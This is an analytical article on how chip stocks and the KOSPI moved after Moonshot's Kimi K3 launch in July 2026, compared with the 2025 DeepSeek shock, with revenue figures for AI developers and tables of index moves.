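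OpenAI's figures are even less useful for judging K3. Its annualized revenue was almost $50 billion at the end of September, below the $70 billion many people had quoted. 吕 attributes most of the difference to accounting. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic can count the full $100 as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only the $80 it receives. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI lost business to K3 or any other competitor.

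None of these figures isolates K3's effect, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also releasing models and changing prices in the same months. Total revenue also doesn't show which customers stayed only because they negotiated a discount. A better test would compare payments to OpenAI and Anthropic from companies that can't use Chinese models, such as some defence contractors, with payments from similar companies that can. If K3 took revenue from the two developers, the second group's payments should have grown more slowly than the first's after July.

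### How far open models lag behind

OpenAI and Anthropic can charge a premium for a new model until customers can get an equally good one for less. Sycamore wrote in July that people had long credited the two companies with a lead of six to nine months over Chinese developers. On 3 December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. He based this on Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores.

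The lag depends on the skill and on which models a customer is allowed to use. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Raschka estimated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, so a ban on Chinese models would roughly double the lag for American customers who want an open model.

New American restrictions could also lengthen the lag. Since 19 November the Commerce Department has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot usually has a major release about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

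### Z.ai and MiniMax

A better open model threatens Z.ai and MiniMax more directly because it offers their customers the same things. Someone who uses Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has already accepted a Chinese developer, so Khan's objection wouldn't stop them from switching to K3. Open weights wouldn't keep them with Z.ai either, since K3 has them too. On a marketplace such as OpenRouter, a programmer can switch models by changing a name in the code. OpenAI and Anthropic have popular apps and contracts with large companies, which make their customers slower to leave.

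Z.ai still had advantages in price and chip supply after the launch. Its GLM-5.2 model cost about a third as much as K3 per task, so customers who cared most about price had reason to stay. Moonshot ran short of processors and had to turn new subscribers away. Z.ai brought more than 50,000 additional Chinese-made chips into use, according to a LatePost headline from 10 August.

Sales at both companies grew quickly in spite of K3. These figures come from LatePost, with Z.ai's first-half revenue converted from 954 million yuan:

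| | Revenue, first half of 2026 | The same pace over a year | Annual rate reported for August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $142 million | $284 million | $1.6 billion |
| MiniMax | $117 million | $234 million | more than $800 million |

By August Z.ai was selling at more than five times its average pace in the first half, and MiniMax at more than three times. Some of that growth must have come before K3, because sales were already rising during the first half. LatePost warns that neither company has clearly said whether its annual rate covers only recurring income or extrapolates from all recent sales, including one-off projects. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that sales collapsed in the way that the 42% fall in Z.ai's share price over two days might suggest. K3 may have slowed their growth, but the market for Chinese models was growing fast enough for all three companies to sell more.

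K3 had made Moonshot much more valuable, but investors still thought Z.ai was worth more. In early September Z.ai's market value was $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot's valuation in its latest funding round was $50 billion, up from $35 billion in July and just over $20 billion in May.

Moonshot's advantage over its Chinese rivals was also at risk. On the Monday after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 Max, which it described as second only to Fable 5. By late August, Alibaba was seeking revenue-sharing agreements for a new open model of its own.

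Z.ai had more trouble producing a competitor to K3. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but better American safeguards against distillation helped delay it, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The new limits on overseas computing could push the launch into 2027. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Z.ai said GLM-5.4 could match models with two to three trillion parameters.

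## How the aftermath compared with 2025

Nvidia's shares recovered nearly all of their DeepSeek loss in under four weeks and set a new record within five months. After K3, American chip shares also returned to their pre-launch level, but by early December they had fallen about a quarter below it, and the KOSPI had fallen almost as far. News reports mostly attributed these later losses to causes other than K3.

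| | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The surprise | Low training cost | Performance close to the best American models |
| Nvidia on the first full trading day | −17.0% | −2.2% |
| Where the falls spread | Chip makers and power companies, while Amazon and Meta rose | Chip makers, hyperscalers, Japan, Taiwan and Moonshot's Chinese rivals |
| The market beforehand | Nvidia 5% below its record | SOX about 15% below its record |
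| South Korea's exposure | On the fringes of the AI rally | Two memory makers worth half of the KOSPI |
| The KOSPI's first session | −0.8% | −4.5% |
| Afterwards | Nvidia at a new record in June 2025 | SOX back to its pre-launch level by the end of September, then down 26% by 4 December |

The losses in 2025 fit a fear that AI would need less hardware. Constellation Energy, which sells electricity to data centres, fell 21% on 27 January. Amazon and Meta rose, presumably because investors thought the two companies could now buy less equipment. In July 2026 the hyperscalers fell along with their suppliers, which better fits a worry about how much the data centres would earn.

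Holidays delayed the reaction on Seoul's stock market both times. In 2025 the exchange was closed for the Lunar New Year until Friday 31 January, when SK Hynix fell 9.9%, more than twice its loss on 20 July 2026. But the KOSPI barely moved on 31 January 2025 because SK Hynix was still a fairly small part of the index.

### The recovery after January 2025

Nvidia's closing prices show two recoveries, with a much bigger fall between them:

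| 2025 | Nvidia's close | |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | $142.62 | Last close before the shock |
| 27 January | $118.42 | |
| 28 January | $128.99 | Up 8.9% in a day |
| 3 February | $116.66 | After new tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China |
| 20 February | $140.11 | Within 2% of the pre-shock price |
| 4 April | $94.31 | After tariffs on nearly all imports |
| 25 June | $154.31 | A new record |
| 31 December | $186.50 | |

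Bargain hunters probably drove much of the rebound on 28 January 2025, since little had changed overnight. A more lasting reason for the recovery was that hyperscalers kept ordering chips.

Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their cloud services within days, and neither cut its spending plans. Meta kept to its plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025. Alphabet announced $75 billion on 4 February and ended up spending more. Amazon announced about $100 billion on 6 February.

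Executives also gave investors a reason to think cheap models would be good for chip makers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" on social media as the sell-off began. Nvidia argued that reasoning models such as R1 would need much more computing for each answer. On 26 February it reported quarterly revenue 78% higher than a year earlier, but its shares fell 8.5% the next day.

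Nvidia's April low followed President Trump's announcement of sweeping tariffs on 2 April and had little to do with DeepSeek. He paused most of the tariffs a week later, and Nvidia rose 18.7% that day. A truce between the United States and China in May and large chip orders from the Gulf states helped the stock return to its January level in June. Someone who bought Nvidia at the close on 27 January, thinking investors had overreacted to DeepSeek, had lost 20% by early April but was eventually right.

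### The last week of July 2026

Moonshot released K3's weights on Monday 27 July, and there is little sign that investors responded. The KOSPI rose 0.97% to 6,755.75, about 1% below its last close before K3. *KOSPI ends slightly higher after intraday swings* (Lee, 2026) linked the index's swings between gains and losses that day to the Shanghai debut of the Chinese memory maker CXMT. In New York the S&P 500 hardly moved. Moonshot had promised the weights eleven days earlier, so investors had little reason to be surprised when it released them on schedule.

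CXMT's shares rose 466% on their first day. On Tuesday the KOSPI fell nearly 11%, to around 6,000, and triggered its eighth circuit breaker of the year. Roytburg lists three explanations in circulation:

- CXMT could use the money from its share sale to compete with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.
- A Chinese company had reportedly begun mass-producing a type of lithography machine, used to print circuits on chips, that had long come from abroad.
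- Investors feared that the hyperscalers were spending too much.

Matt Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush, rejected the first two. Chinese chip makers had been able to buy such lithography machines for years, but they lacked a more advanced kind that only the Dutch company ASML makes. CXMT's memory was going mostly into Chinese computers and phones. Memory was also still scarce, and prices in new quarterly contracts were 20% to 30% higher. Bryson argued that if the hyperscalers cut their orders, memory prices would fall immediately and everyone would know.

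Some accounts of that Tuesday do mention K3. ABC News' *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 9% on heavy selling* (2026), an Associated Press report, says analysts saw competition from Chinese AI start-ups and chip makers as a big factor. Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* lists K3 alongside CXMT and concerns about spending. The losses point more towards CXMT. By midday Samsung was down 12% and SK Hynix 12.7%, while Taiwan's index, dominated by TSMC, was down 3.9%. One would expect a new memory supplier to hurt memory makers most, whereas a better Chinese language model should have worried TSMC's shareholders too.

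SK Hynix reported results on Wednesday 29 July. Profit had risen 557% but was less than investors had expected, according to a headline carried beside 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至3.10%* (2026). The shares dropped 19%, Axios reports.

The SOX rebounded 8% on Thursday, and on Friday the KOSPI was up 13% at one point, with SK Hynix up more than 27% and Samsung more than 20%, according to headlines beside 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨幅收窄至2%* (2026). Microsoft had gained $450 billion of market value in a day. Such large moves in both directions are hard to explain by changes in what people knew about Chinese AI, and the leveraged funds in Seoul had to buy after rises as well as sell after falls.

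### Axios's figure for the SOX

Axios reported that the Nasdaq 100 closed on 28 July at 9.5% below its 2 June record, and that the SOX chip index was "down 4.5%" over the same period. This seems to contradict the reports that chip shares had entered a bear market, since it suggests they fell less than technology shares overall.

The difference comes from the starting date. The SOX set its own record of 14,634.72 on 22 June, almost three weeks after the Nasdaq 100. On the morning of 27 July in New York it stood at 11,546.47, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌2%，报11546.47点* (2026):

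11,546 ÷ 14,635 ≈ 0.79

The SOX was therefore 21% below its record even before Tuesday, when it fell by as much as 6% during the day, according to Roytburg. Axios's figure, which runs to Tuesday's close, can also be right only if the SOX rose by more than a fifth, and probably by about a quarter, between 2 and 22 June. That is a lot for three weeks, but it fits the steep rise that Roque and Sosnick described. Axios's figure doesn't show most of the fall because it measures from before that rise.

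### August to early December

American chip shares recovered over the next two months. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, gives the SOX's level at the end of September as 12,628.62. Its level on 15 July, the day before K3's launch, can be worked out from two facts. The index closed on 17 July more than 20% below its record, so below 11,708, after falls of 4.3% and 1.6%:

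11,708 ÷ (0.957 × 0.984) ≈ 12,430

By the end of September the SOX had regained everything it lost after the launch, since it had reached at least the highest level it could have been at on 15 July. The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index of companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, set a record in October.

Chip shares then fell for two months, by 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November. The SOX had not lost more than 10% in consecutive months since 2008. These were the largest falls of the autumn, with the causes that news reports gave or the events that came with them:

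| | Fall | Reported cause or accompanying event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October | KOSPI −7.4% at midday | Advances by CXMT |
| 30 October | SOX down over 7% by late morning | Intel down 28% |
| 5 November | SOX −12.3% | Borrowing costs, fear of a bubble, American elections |
| 20 November | SOX −10.7% | Doubts about AI investment, turmoil at Nvidia |
| 24 November | SOX −7.9% | Reversal of the previous day's rally |
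| 25 November | KOSPI −6.2% | Expected memory oversupply, American tariffs |
| 4 December | SOX −6.4%, KOSPI −5.0% | Weak revenue at OpenAI |

#### Memory makers

At midday on 13 October, Samsung was down 7.7% and SK Hynix 8.8%, after reports that CXMT's latest progress would make it a stronger rival. Chan (2026), in *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 7% on semiconductor share sell-off*, put the KOSPI at 5,914.35, its lowest since late July. The previous close must have been about 6,390, so the index was already 6% below its last close before K3 when that day's fall began. South Korean shares had missed much of the recovery in American shares.

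By November, Morgan Stanley was warning of a "profit cliff" in 2028, when new factories would let supply catch up with demand. Goldman Sachs expected the shortage of DRAM, the main kind of working memory, to shrink from 5.1% of demand in 2027 to 1.2% in 2028. It also expected prices for conventional DRAM and for flash storage each to drop about 20%, and cut its target price for SK Hynix from 3.5 million won to 2 million. On 25 November, SK Hynix fell 11.1% and Samsung 9.9%, and the KOSPI closed at 4,697.51, 48% below its June record. *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh* (Park, 2026) also mentions speculation that the Trump administration was preparing new tariffs.

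Current sales were still strong. South Korea's exports, led by chips, doubled from a year earlier to a record of more than $121.6 billion in November, according to *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (Lee, 2026). Investors were selling because of what they expected memory makers to earn in two years' time.

#### The cost of paying for AI

The fall on 5 November was the SOX's worst since March 2020. AMD lost 17.3%, Micron 17.5% and Nvidia 9.3%, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes months of worry that expensive borrowing would slow data centre construction. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences what companies pay to borrow, had risen above 5.30% in October. Democrats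 had also just won the midterm elections, which made government-forced pauses in construction more likely.

This resembles Slok's July warning that debt could become too expensive for the next data centre to be worth building. Later in November, David Chung of the advisory firm Redpoint Partners made a related point, saying that higher yields on American technology companies' bonds showed growing doubt that AI investments would pay off. He also thought the South Korean government's rescue plans could not offset selling by foreign investors. Foreigners had sold a net 55 trillion won of KOSPI shares since September, while the government's stabilization fund and other likely domestic buyers could spend at most 35 trillion, according to *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans* (Lee, 2026).

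#### Nvidia's own crisis

Nvidia's shares were still up around 10% for the year at the end of October, at about $205, but fell 25% in November, to $152.55. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November over a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that congressional committees were also investigating the suspected diversion of Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

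Nvidia rose 31.5% on the day Huang came back as CEO, according to CNA's *Jensen Huang’s stunning return as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Chip shares as a group lost most of their gain the next day (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*, 2026). Nvidia's November figures are therefore a poor measure of what investors thought about AI demand, let alone K3.

#### OpenAI's revenue

The KOSPI had risen for six straight sessions by 3 December, and the SOX closed that day just above 10,000. On 4 December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target. The SOX fell to 9,362.48 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*), and Nvidia was down 8.5% during the morning (每日经济新闻, 2026, *美股半导体板块集体重挫 SOX指数跌7% 英伟达、AMD、博通、英特尔跌幅均超过8%*).

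Of all the autumn's bad news, this shortfall comes closest to sellers' fear in July that AI services would bring in too little money to pay for the data centres. But The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026) attributes it to slow sales of OpenAI's latest GPT model and doesn't mention K3. Customers could also have gone to Anthropic or Google, or spent less than OpenAI had hoped.

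These closing figures show the net change since K3's launch. The first column gives the 15 July close for the SOX and the 16 July close for the Korean shares. The empty cell marks a missing closing figure.

| | Before K3 | 25 November | 4 December | Change since K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOX | about 12,430 | | 9,362 | −25% |
| KOSPI | 6,821 | 4,698 | 5,242 | −23% |
| Samsung Electronics | 255,000 won | 170,700 won | 188,800 won | −26% |
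| SK Hynix | 1,842,000 won | 1,030,000 won | 1,250,000 won | −32% |

### Whether 2025 was a good guide

Moorhead said in July that investors were repeating their overreaction of 2025, which suggests buying after the fall and waiting. Financial News similarly noted in a headline that the market had surged within a year of the DeepSeek shock. This strategy worked for American chip shares for about ten weeks, but by early December it had failed, at least for the time being. An investor who bought the KOSPI at its close on 20 July had lost 20% by 4 December. In mid-June 2025, the same length of time after the DeepSeek shock, Nvidia was roughly back at its pre-shock price.

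A single recovery is weak evidence for a general rule, and the 2025 recovery depended partly on luck. If Trump had not paused the tariffs in April 2025, people might now remember the DeepSeek shock as the start of a long decline. The recovery does show that a cheap Chinese model need not reduce chip orders, but not that investors will always pay as much for chip companies' shares.

Share prices were also much higher before the 2026 sell-off. A share of SK Hynix cost 221,000 won before the DeepSeek shock and 1,842,000 won before K3's launch, more than eight times as much. Samsung's share price was nearly five times its level before the DeepSeek shock.

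Profits had grown enormously along with share prices, so high prices alone don't prove that the shares were expensive. Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo calculated in late July that chip shares cost nearly 19 times their expected annual earnings. At that price, investors were allowing for earnings growth of 28%, compared with actual growth of almost 70%, and Kwon thought they were overreacting. But price-to-earnings ratios can be misleading for memory makers. Their profits rise and fall with memory prices, so their shares tend to look cheapest just before profits drop. If Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley are right about 2028, earnings in 2026 were a poor basis for valuing SK Hynix.

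Investors had also changed their minds about capital spending. News of more spending had ended the DeepSeek scare, but in July 2026 it made them wonder how long the spending could last. On 5 February 2025, the day after Alphabet announced its $75 billion plan, Alphabet's shares fell about 7% but Nvidia's rose 5%, because more spending by the hyperscalers was good news for their suppliers. By the time Alphabet raised its plan again in July 2026, its quarterly capital spending had exceeded its operating cash flow, $44.9 billion against $39.1 billion, Axios reports. Alphabet's shares fell again, but this time chip shares fell in the same week.

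The 2025 precedent was a better guide to American shares than to Korean ones. On 20 November the KOSPI was 46.6% below its peak for the year, compared with 27.7% for the main indices in both Taiwan and Japan and 18.1% for the Nasdaq. The Nasdaq included software companies and hyperscalers as well as chip makers, whereas two companies that sell memory accounted for half of the KOSPI's value. CXMT threatened those two companies in a way that nobody had threatened Nvidia in 2025.

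The gap between the US and South Korean declines depends on the starting date and the stocks compared. From their June records to 4 December, the SOX fell 36% and the KOSPI 42%, but measured from just before K3's launch, the SOX fell slightly more. Over the longer run, Nvidia did worse than either index. At $152.55 at the end of November, it was only 7% above its price on the Friday before the DeepSeek shock. SK Hynix had lost nearly a third of its value since K3 but still traded at more than five times its price on that Friday.
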